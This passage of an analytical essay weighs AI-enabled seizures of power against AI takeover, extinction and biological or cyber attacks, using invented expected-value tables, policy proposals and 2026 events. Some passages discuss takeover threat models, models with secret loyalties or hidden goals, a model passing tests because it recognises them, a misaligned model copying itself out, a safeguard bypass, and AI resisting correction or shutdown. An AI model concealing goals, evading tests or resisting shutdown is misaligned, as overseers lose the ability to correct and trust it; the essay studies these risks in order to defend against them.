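A human ruler might deliberately cause suffering, which would be worse than wasting the future. MacAskill thinks people who became global dictators would be more likely than others to have "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). They might torture their enemies for entertainment. An AI system with alien goals would have no such motive, and hurting people is not generally useful for reaching other goals.

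Davidson also worries about human error, such as mishandling threats from a rival power. He thinks any AI able to take over would be too capable to make such costly mistakes. This seems a weaker reason than cruelty because, as he acknowledges, a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid these mistakes too.

The main counterargument is that AI would be far more likely than a dictator to kill everyone. Almost no capable person wants humanity to die out, but many of the goals that AI might acquire by accident would be incompatible with human survival. One commenter thought this too generous to dictators, because Hitler needed supporters, and a similar ruler who could replace them with machines might kill more than 95% of humanity. Another replied that most human desires, such as being loved or feared, involve other people, so a ruler would want to keep some of them alive. This argument would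 be weaker if AI companions could satisfy the same desires.

One commenter argued that a dictator's cruelty might also be mostly local, because people who seek power can have terrible plans for those around them but rarely care what happens in other galaxies. Most of a spacefaring civilisation might therefore live well. The reply was that most people have opinions about how everyone should live, some of them ugly, and that a ruler might seize distant resources to survive longer.

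One reader of Davidson's post thought, with significant uncertainty, that its arguments favoured human takeover over AI takeover. That seems right for anyone who expects alignment to be hard, because the AI that took over would probably have little of the kindness Davidson describes. His own conclusion is more plausible if alignment is easy, but AI takeover would then be much less likely.

### If the ruler were kind

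80,000 Hours suggests several reasons why life under a permanent human ruler might be comfortable, though it finds none especially compelling. AI could create so much wealth that most people lived better than the richest do today, if the ruler let them. A ruler who could never lose power would have no practical reason to censor people or torture dissidents, but might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. The ruler might be a capable person who took power reluctantly to stop a race to build unsafe AI. MacAskill adds that a dictator might reflect carefully on their values or choose to give up power.

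King Leopold II's rule of the Congo shows the danger of power without limits. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, but he ruled the Congo as his private property. His agents used killing, mutilation and hostage-taking to force people to collect rubber, and probably millions died. Greed drove much of this cruelty, and a ruler with robot workers would not need forced labour. But people whose work was no longer needed would have nothing to bargain with if the ruler turned against them.

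Even a kind ruler could make terrible moral mistakes. A Roman emperor who was generous by the standards of his time would still have kept slaves, and if his values had become permanent, slavery might have too. A modern ruler could have blind spots just as serious, with nobody able to correct them. 80,000 Hours accepts that a ruler who cared about doing right might reflect more than a free society would, but the ruler would draw on a much narrower range of experience.

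Dictatorship would also remove the need to compromise. If half of humanity wanted to protect nature on Earth and the other half wanted to settle distant galaxies, a compromise could give both nearly everything they wanted. A dictator who cared only about space might cover the Earth in factories to get there slightly sooner.

### Avoiding suffering

People who agreed on all of this might still rank the three outcomes differently, because they care about different things. Some invented figures show how much the ranking depends on the weight given to suffering. The best future humanity could realistically reach scores 100. The last three columns subtract suffering from happiness, counting suffering equally, four times as heavily or ten times as heavily.

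| Permanent outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Equal weight | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by a few people | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Rule by AI | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Extinction, with no replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If suffering gets no extra weight, extinction is the worst outcome and human rule the least bad. If suffering gets ten times the weight, human rule is the worst, because a few cruel rulers would cause so much of it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the right weight at around four to ten. Within that range, human rule becomes worse than AI rule at about 4.4 and worse than extinction at 6. At weights above 12.5, extinction is preferable to either kind of rule, unless the civilisations that replaced humanity suffered too.

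### Seeking the best possible future

MacAskill's main concern is how far the future might fall short of its best. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding extinction and other near-total losses this century, including misaligned AI takeover, but he expects the future after that to be less than 10% as good as it could be. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, and the best possible future scores 100 points, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Making every surviving future ideal would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, 36 times as many.

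Dictatorship is not necessarily worse than extinction, because stopping a dictator would not make the future ideal. If an ordinary future is worth 10 points, one under a human dictator 5, and extinction 0, then preventing an otherwise certain dictatorship gains 5 points and preventing otherwise certain extinction gains 10. Still, a dictatorship could destroy most of the future's value without destroying humanity's potential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a stable global regime that a revolution could overthrow but almost certainly never would.

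On this view, material comfort would make up for little of the loss. MacAskill suggests that a world like ours without its obvious faults might be only slightly better than today's, compared with the best possible world. A small chance of an excellent result can therefore matter more than the most likely result. If a dictator had a 5% chance of reflecting well enough to reach a future worth 90 points, that chance would add 4.5 points to the expected value of the dictatorship. An AI system with nearly the right values might have a similar chance, and the ranking could depend on which chance was greater. MacAskill would rather reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which many moral views can flourish and society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes. A permanent ruler who refused to reconsider their views would prevent that.

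### Valuing political freedom for itself

For people who value self-government for its own sake, a permanent ruler would be a grave loss even if nobody was ever hungry or afraid. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, rejects benevolent dictatorship by people or AI. It credits the success of the United States to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents, and concludes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." Anthropic's constitution also gives weight to whether the process that shapes the future is fair, inclusive and legitimate, as well as to the outcome.

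Some defenders of democracy value it differently. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* treats democracy as merely the least bad system people have tried, and warns that making it permanent would prevent anything better. Someone who agreed with this view would judge a ruler by the results of their rule.

Extinction is probably the worst outcome for people who value freedom for itself, because it would end everyone's freedom along with their lives. Human rule and AI rule would be much closer to equally bad, since neither would let most people govern themselves. They might differ in how much of people's lives they controlled. A human ruler would be more likely to have opinions about religion or family life and to impose them. An AI system indifferent to such things might let people run their own towns, but it might also have no reason to let them keep the land.

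## Whether protection against one threat increases another

A precaution against one of these threats can make another more likely. The main conflict is over how many people should have powerful AI. Keeping it from terrorists, or ending a reckless race between developers, may leave it with a few executives or officials, the people best placed to seize power. Making it available to everyone, including terrorists, would help people keep one another in check but make attacks easier.

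In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepts that concentrated power could have benefits. A sole developer would have no competitors and so less reason to skimp on safety, which might reduce the risk of AI takeover. Terrorists would find it much harder to get dangerous AI if only one organisation had any. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. But the struggle to become that country or developer might be very dangerous, because rivals would fear losing permanently and might take desperate risks. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would increase or reduce the other threats overall.

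### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal.

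Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

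Punishment would not deter attackers who were willing to die, and censorship would only delay the spread of the idea. Bostrom concludes that police would have to stop every attack while someone was still preparing it. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The hourly cost per person is about 1.6 cents, roughly 1/600 of what the AI guards in *AGI and Lock-in* would have cost in 2022.

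Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, wants to carry out such an attack, and each year the system wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It would accuse eight million innocent people a year, a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

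Some black balls (technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them) would also require a global authority able to overrule governments, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else. Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower would be enough for this narrow purpose. However, a ruler who can monitor everyone and has no foreign rivals is also the ruler most likely to stay in power permanently.

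Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not judge whether the protection would be worth it overall. But he doubts that governments could safely wait for a black ball to appear, because the surveillance would take years to build and they might have only hours or days of warning. They could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". To make abuse harder, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

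*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the people who ran the surveillance could use it to stay in power. They could easily extend it from mass murder to ordinary crime, and then to peaceful protest. Malicious people would also have a strong reason to seek jobs inside the system. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment might stop a deadly pandemic without surveillance.

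Surveillance might create attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but if Ćirković is right, a repressive system would have to stop more attacks than a tolerant one.

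Whether surveillance is worth the risk depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is, and Bostrom's remedy makes sense only against something far worse than an ordinary pandemic. In the first section's invented example, a biological attack had an expected loss of 0.02% of future value, and a permanent dictatorship removed 20%. Surveillance that prevented the attack entirely would still do net harm in the long run if it raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by more than 0.1 percentage points. But if a new technology had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, surveillance that removed the danger would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of dictatorship by more than 50 percentage points.

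### Restricted access and open weights

Developers can restrict dangerous abilities without watching everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cyber security and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cyber security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. When the company introduced this arrangement in June, Fable 5 passed requests on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

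A terrorist now has to get around the safeguards or pose as a legitimate laboratory, while defenders can use the full model. The arrangement does little to concentrate power in general, because the public gets the same model for most tasks. However, hacking would be one of the most useful abilities in a coup, and a private company decides who gets access to it. The arrangement also does almost nothing to prevent loss of control, since a misaligned model could cause trouble inside the company before either version was released.

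Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, prevents anyone from keeping the model for themselves and lets independent researchers search it for hidden goals. But if they find any, nobody can recall the copies, and terrorists can try to remove the model's safeguards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

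Open weights also equalise power less than they seem to, because a government with a million times as many chips as a newspaper could run a million times as many copies of the same model.

The US government may struggle to stop the publication of model weights in any case. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the court's rulings leave the government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to protect free speech.

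AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap persists, restricting access to the best models mainly gives defenders time to prepare. This delay protects less against terrorists than a permanent barrier would, but it also gives a would-be dictator less of an advantage. In an intelligence explosion, though, a lead of a few months might be enough to seize power.

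### One project in place of many

Governments could go further and merge the leading developers into a single national or international project. Suppose five companies are racing, and each has a 4% chance of losing control of its AI. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is about 18%. A single project as careful as each of the companies would cut this to 4%, and without competitors it might be more careful still. The benefit would be smaller if the companies used similar methods, because they would tend to fail together.

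A single project would also have fewer sites to guard against thieves. But whoever ran it would have no domestic rivals. Assuming a human takeover is as bad as an AI takeover, the merger in this example does net harm if it raises the chance of a human takeover by more than about 14 percentage points.

A national AI project would not end the race with other countries and might speed it up, since they would see a rival government preparing to dominate them. An international project might end the race and let several countries veto dangerous decisions. Bostrom gives reasons to expect countries to be slow to agree on one. Many scientists who built the first atomic bomb wanted international control of nuclear energy, but governments paid them little attention, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb within four years. Countries then shared a fear of nuclear war for decades but disarmed only to a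 limited extent. Even if governments agreed on a joint AI project, a faction that captured it would face no outside power with comparable AI.

### Government power to block releases

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June creating a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered its own foreign employees, and it had to shut the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg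 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order unprecedented.

The department's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had got around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read some software and fix the flaws. The company said that the demonstration it saw had uncovered only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave outsiders little to check its account against.

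The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials approved in July.

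In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that companies need permission in practice although no law requires it. By October the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries about what a president could do with the same power. For example, the administration could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

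People with different politics share the concern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as licensing in practice. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which might start with safety and later include restrictions on speech.

There is also a case for making the reviews compulsory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should not have been voluntary, since a reckless developer could refuse to take part. According to an article in Just Security, however, the president could not lawfully have required reviews without authority from Congress. Since June, developers have had good reason to cooperate anyway because they fear what officials might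 do, but that fear restrains the officials much less than a law would.

A government power to block releases could keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, and it limits what a company's executives can do. It is less useful against loss of control, because developers train and use models internally before releasing them. It also strengthens the head of government, whom Amodei and *Paths to extreme power concentration* consider a greater danger than company executives. In the June episode, one department was able to withdraw a product offered to hundreds of millions of people in about a day, without a public explanation. Nothing suggests that anyone was planning a coup, and the models returned within three weeks. Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI, so blocking access may also encourage more countries to join the race.

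Several proposals would keep the power to impose bans but make it harder to abuse. Anthropic wants a law that sets out a clear and transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants compulsory disclosure, review by judges and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn a ban. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing the level of computing power or ability that triggers them. Judges might be too slow to stop short bans. An eighteen-day ban could decide who had the best AI during an election and end before a court ruled on it.

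### Emergencies that outlast their cause

A government can gain new powers in a disaster and later refuse to give them up. Egypt's state of emergency after Sadat's assassination lasted from 1981 until 2012. The German government suspended basic liberties the day after the Reichstag fire in 1933, and never restored them under Nazi rule. Many emergency powers end, however. For example, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years.

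AI could make emergency powers easier to keep. Tracing infections by hand takes thousands of staff, who eventually have to return to other work. An AI system that searched everyone's messages for signs of an outbreak or a cyber attack could keep running at little cost, and the government could start using it to find its opponents. An AI scare might be even more dangerous. If a model escaped and the government responded by seizing the country's data centres, the government might remove a real danger but also acquire much of what it needed for a coup.

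Caplan warns in extracts on Econlib that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He says he has never lost a night's sleep over this. His argument is much weaker if the fears are justified, because doing nothing could then be the greater mistake.

The link between disasters and dictatorship gives people who fear a seizure of power another reason to prevent pandemics. Suppose again that a major biological attack has a 20% chance of happening, and that one such attack in a hundred leads to a permanent dictatorship that removes 20% of future value. The expected loss through dictatorship is then

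20% × 1% × 20% = 0.04%

This is twice the 0.02% loss from the chance that the attack itself ends civilisation. Better vaccines and air filters would reduce both losses without giving anyone new powers.

Laws can also make emergency powers expire unless legislators vote to renew them, but this offers little protection once a ruler controls the legislature. Egypt's parliament, for example, repeatedly renewed the country's state of emergency.

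### Measures that help with several threats

Some measures help against several threats without requiring a choice between concentrating AI and spreading it. For example, an auditor who searches a model for hidden goals may find a secret loyalty that an executive planted or an unintended goal that arose in training. 80,000 Hours therefore expects audits to reduce the risks of both human takeover and AI takeover. But these audits don't protect against robots that openly obey a president, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may pass without being safe.

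Securing a model's weights makes it harder for terrorists or foreign spies to steal them, and for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Strict controls inside the company can also stop an executive from tampering with training unnoticed. Neither measure protects against people with legitimate control of the model, and too much secrecy could help those people because fewer employees would know what is going on.

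Such employees can warn the public about a secret loyalty or a skipped safety test if the law protects them from retaliation. This safeguard works only while people still do the research. The director of the fictional Project Prometheus had few human colleagues left who could report him.

Companies could also publish what their models can do and the principles they train them to follow. Outsiders could then object if, for example, those principles allowed the models to help with a coup. But a company could publish one set of principles and secretly train its models on another. Detailed accounts of a model's skills in hacking or biology might also help attackers. Showing those details only to trusted auditors would reduce that risk, provided the auditors were independent.

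AI that refused unlawful orders would help protect against terrorists, criminals and people plotting to seize power. It would fail if a ruler first changed the law or appointed judges who approved everything. It could also conflict with efforts to prevent loss of control, because people need to be able to correct and shut down AI systems even when the systems disagree. A robot that stays where it is because it judges a general's orders illegal would be a safeguard, but one that fights the general or resists being switched off could be the start of an AI takeover. It is probably safer to let AI refuse to act but never resist correction, though a ruler could then retrain a system that had refused.

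Finally, developers could share their strongest systems with several overseers, such as legislators, courts and independent auditors, so that no one group had much better AI than the others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests a related check, requiring the US Senate to approve major government uses of AI, as it does senior officials. The paper argues that an AI system deserves more scrutiny than one employee because it might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. A Senate loyal to the president might approve a dangerous system anyway.

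Sharing a model with overseers also creates more opportunities for theft. If ten overseers each held a copy and each had a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be nearly 10%. Letting them use the model through a monitored connection would avoid most of this risk, but the developer could then cut them off during a crisis. To prevent this, an overseer would need its own copy or a guarantee of access from someone more powerful than the developer.

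Hadshar warns that stronger oversight may only change who can seize power. If officials supervise AI companies more closely, an executive will find it harder to stage a coup, but the officials may find it easier. Dividing supervision among several institutions that don't answer to the same person would reduce this danger.

### Warnings that backfire

Talking about a seizure of power could also make one more likely. 80,000 Hours fears that publicity could give ambitious people the idea, provoke opposition from those who would benefit from concentrated power, or make people rush to seize power before someone else does. Bostrom describes a similar dilemma for the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. To persuade other scientists to keep such work secret, Szilard had to explain why it was dangerous, which spread the idea further.

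Hadshar suggests using less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". She also prefers work that is hard for a plotter to misuse, such as developing audits, over detailed descriptions of how a coup might succeed. The risk of giving rulers the basic idea seems small, since they already know that obedient soldiers are useful. A scramble for power is more worrying, because if the leaders of two AI projects each became convinced that the other was about to take over, both might see striking first as self-defence.

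## How to divide effort among the threats

How best to divide effort depends on how neglected each threat is as well as how large it is. Another researcher or another million dollars may do more good on a smaller threat that almost nobody works on than on a larger one that already occupies thousands of people. Seizure of power through AI is by far the most neglected of the four threats, at least if one counts only people who work on AI's role in it.

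### Where people and money go now

80,000 Hours knew in September 2025 of a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who were working on the risk that AI would concentrate power. Even fewer did so full time. It knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists 13 projects supported by a programme of about that size. One recipient is forecasting how likely different kinds of lock-in are, and another is studying how governments might abuse AI surveillance. Others are less directly related to the danger of a coup, such as a project to build a system that would let news organisations charge AI companies for using their articles.

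More funding became available in 2026. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered newcomers seed funding and introductions to other funders. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026), which closed in July, offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, in twelve areas, including the detection of secret loyalties and the misuse of autonomous weapons. If Longview made twenty grants of $1 million each, it would spend $20 million, five times as much as the earlier round.

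Loss of control gets far more effort. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on related matters such as policy, compared with about 400 in total in 2022. One reader thought the count had missed dozens of organisations. Not everyone in the field works on loss of control, but it has long been the field's main concern.

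The largest funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, forty times the size of the $4 million round on power concentration, will support Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 when it published these figures.

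Charitable spending on cyber attacks is harder to isolate. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will spend about $250 million in 2026 on a programme that combines cyber security with biosecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Charity is a tiny part of the effort, though. Governments spend billions on defence against disease, and businesses and governments spend something like $200 billion a year on computer security because they lose money when attackers succeed. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to stop a coup ten years from now.

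### Gaps in the law and in company rules

European, Californian and New York rules for advanced AI all concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. "Concentration of power" appears only in a long list of examples to consider when looking for further risks, along with harm to the environment and illegal content. A company could consider it, decide that its model poses no such risk, and not assess it further.

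Other parts of the code would help a little. Its definition of insider threats includes senior management, which gives companies a reason to stop their executives from tampering with a model. The provision on manipulation could apply to an AI adviser that misled ministers. But the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not stop an army from buying robots that obey one person.

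*California SB 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish their methods for managing "catastrophic risk". A risk qualifies if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

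If a president ordered robots to surround the legislature and nobody was hurt, the harm would be too small for the law to cover. Even if the robots killed a hundred people, the case would not qualify, because the president would be supervising them and they would be under their user's control. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and in a constitutional crisis people would disagree about what was lawful. The law is better suited to secret loyalties. A model that secretly worked for an executive while an army used it would arguably be evading its user's control, though the law would still require deaths, injuries or damage on the same scale.

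New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies can go further than these laws require. In 2025 the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that could automate AI research, but none set one for helping a person seize power. Anthropic's constitution names such a seizure among the most catastrophic outcomes, but teaching models a principle is a weaker safeguard than a test the company must pass before releasing them. Longview Philanthropy wants to fund work on stronger policies, such as "red lines" for what a developer will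 supply to a government, and public rules for the models it builds for armies or for its own use.

Ordinary law already forbids coups, and constitutions divide power to prevent them, but those protections mostly take effect after someone has given an illegal order. The new AI laws require developers to look for certain dangers before anyone exploits them, but those dangers do not yet include a seizure of power.

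### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei dealt with the two kinds of danger separately in his essay on AI policy. He proposed compulsory testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified outside body would test for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release or withdraw it only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism.

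For state power, he instead suggested changes to civil-liberties law. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would oversee fully autonomous weapons, and judges might have an off switch. Governments could not use these weapons against their own people, and could no longer buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk for domestic surveillance. Anyone facing action by a government agency would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the agency used in that case.

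This division makes sense because testers can find out whether a model would help someone make a virus, whoever that person is, but cannot tell from its abilities who will command an army that uses it. A government that could block any model for "concentrating power" might also use that authority against its political opponents.

But a secret loyalty is a feature of the model, so testers could look for one while testing the model. Amodei's list of compulsory tests does not include this. The testing half of his plan also started with more support than the half on state power. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing along with the essay and promised it substantial financial backing, while the measures on state power were "policy ideas we should consider". Legislators could easily pass the tests, which give the government more power over AI, and leave the limits on government for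 later.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who compare causes often ask three questions. How much would be lost if nobody solved the problem? How few people are working on it? And how much progress would extra effort bring? The usual names for these are scale, neglectedness and tractability. With some care over definitions, they can be multiplied together:

value of one added person = long-run loss expected from the threat × fraction of the risk removed by doubling the effort ÷ number of people now working on it

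Dividing by the number of people already working on a threat accounts for how neglected it is. One more person increases the total effort by 2% in a field of 50, but by 0.05% in a field of 2,000.

80,000 Hours rates AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing problems, though it gives AI takeover its top rating. It considers the problem potentially very large in scale and extremely neglected. It is much less sure about tractability, because so few people have tried anything. Audits and better security inside AI companies look achievable, but the economic forces that concentrate power may be too strong to resist, and powerful people could remove safeguards that got in their way.

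### A worked example

All the figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. Multiplying the chance by the share of value lost gives the expected long-run loss. The last column is the share of the future's value that one more person working on the threat would be expected to save.

| Threat | Chance | Long-run value lost | Risk removed by doubling effort | Present staff | Value per added person |
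|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lock-in | 5% | 60% | 5% | 50 | 0.00003 |
| Loss of control | 10% | 70% | 10% | 2,000 | 0.0000035 |
| Biological attack | 3% | 2% | 20% | 1,000 | 0.00000012 |

In this example, loss of control is the larger danger, and doubling the effort against it removes a larger fraction of the risk. But an added person does almost nine times as much good working on power lock-in, because that field has one-fortieth as many people. Davidson argues similarly for putting the next researcher on coups.

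The first row assumes that every seizure of power becomes permanent. If only one in twenty did, the value of an added person would fall to 0.0000015, less than half the figure for loss of control. The two values are equal when about 12% of seizures become permanent. The first section's invented chance of 25% would keep power lock-in ahead of loss of control, while the 7% from the discussion of permanence would put it behind, even though it is neglected.

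The number of staff is nearly as uncertain, because it depends on who is counted. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in government, the courts, universities and civil society work to prevent the concentration of power in general. Most of them don't focus on AI, but a judge who defends the independence of the courts also makes an AI-enabled coup harder. If the equivalent of 1,000 such people belonged in the first row, the value of an added person would again be 0.0000015. The case for neglectedness is therefore strongest for work that existing institutions don't do, such as searching models for secret loyalties, and weakest for the general defence of democracy.

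Biological attacks rank far below the other threats because the table counts only long-run losses. If an attack would kill ten million people, a 3% chance of it means 300,000 expected deaths. Doubling the effort would prevent 60,000 of them, or 60 for each of the 1,000 people added, which would be an extraordinary achievement for a career. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could reasonably ignore the last column.

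The table omits cyber attacks because, on their own, they would destroy almost no long-run value. Most defence against them pays for itself by preventing losses. Extra effort probably matters most where organisations can't afford protection, as with small hospitals, or where a break-in could help someone take over an army's AI or steal a powerful model.

### What has to happen first

People often say that humanity must survive the earlier threats before it can worry about later ones. This is true, but it gives less reason to work on the earlier threats than it seems to. Suppose a biological attack has a 1% chance of ending civilisation in the next few years, and a takeover ten years later has a 20% chance of destroying the future's value. The chance of getting through both is

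0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2%

Eliminating the 1% biological risk would raise the chance of avoiding both catastrophes to 80%. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, would raise it to about 80.2%. Neither threat deserves priority just because it comes first, since preventing one is wasted if the other destroys everything.

A better reason to start with early threats is that later ones leave more time. Owen Cotton-Barratt develops this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, extra work brings falling returns, and more people will probably join the effort. If the danger arrives late, these newcomers will have done much of the work by then. If it arrives soon, only the people working now can help. Even without newcomers, 50 people will have done 100 person-years of work if a threat arrives in two years and 500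 if it arrives in ten. If each doubling of the total work removes the same fraction of the risk, an extra person-year now is worth about five times as much in the early case. Preparing for early arrival can therefore be better even if late arrival is more likely.

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives reasons both for delaying work on a danger and for starting early. People who work on a danger long before it arrives may prepare for the wrong version of it. But a field's direction is easier to change while the field is young, and training people or raising money early can multiply the work done later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a thousand people hired in the final year cannot replace a hundred who started ten years earlier.

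Amodei thought 2023 and 2024 were too early for detailed AI laws. It was unclear how AI's dangers would appear or how to test for them, so such laws would probably have required the wrong things. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary rules. He warns that minor requirements can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A legislature may need years to correct such a list, though a company can correct its own in weeks.

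This is a strong reason to wait before settling the details of a test for biological risk, but a much weaker reason to delay rules about who commands AI. A law that requires military robots to obey the courts does not depend on how the robots work. It will also be far easier to pass before a president has such robots, because someone who benefits from the lack of a rule has a reason to block it and more power to do so.

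Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to set such rules early without making their mistakes permanent. Legislators could pass a law that takes effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, so it would do little harm if none ever did. They could also make a law expire unless later legislators renew it. The deadline could be a set number of years or, since twenty years might be far too long in a period of very fast change, a set amount of computation done worldwide. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the initial terms, which favoured the United States, were temporary.

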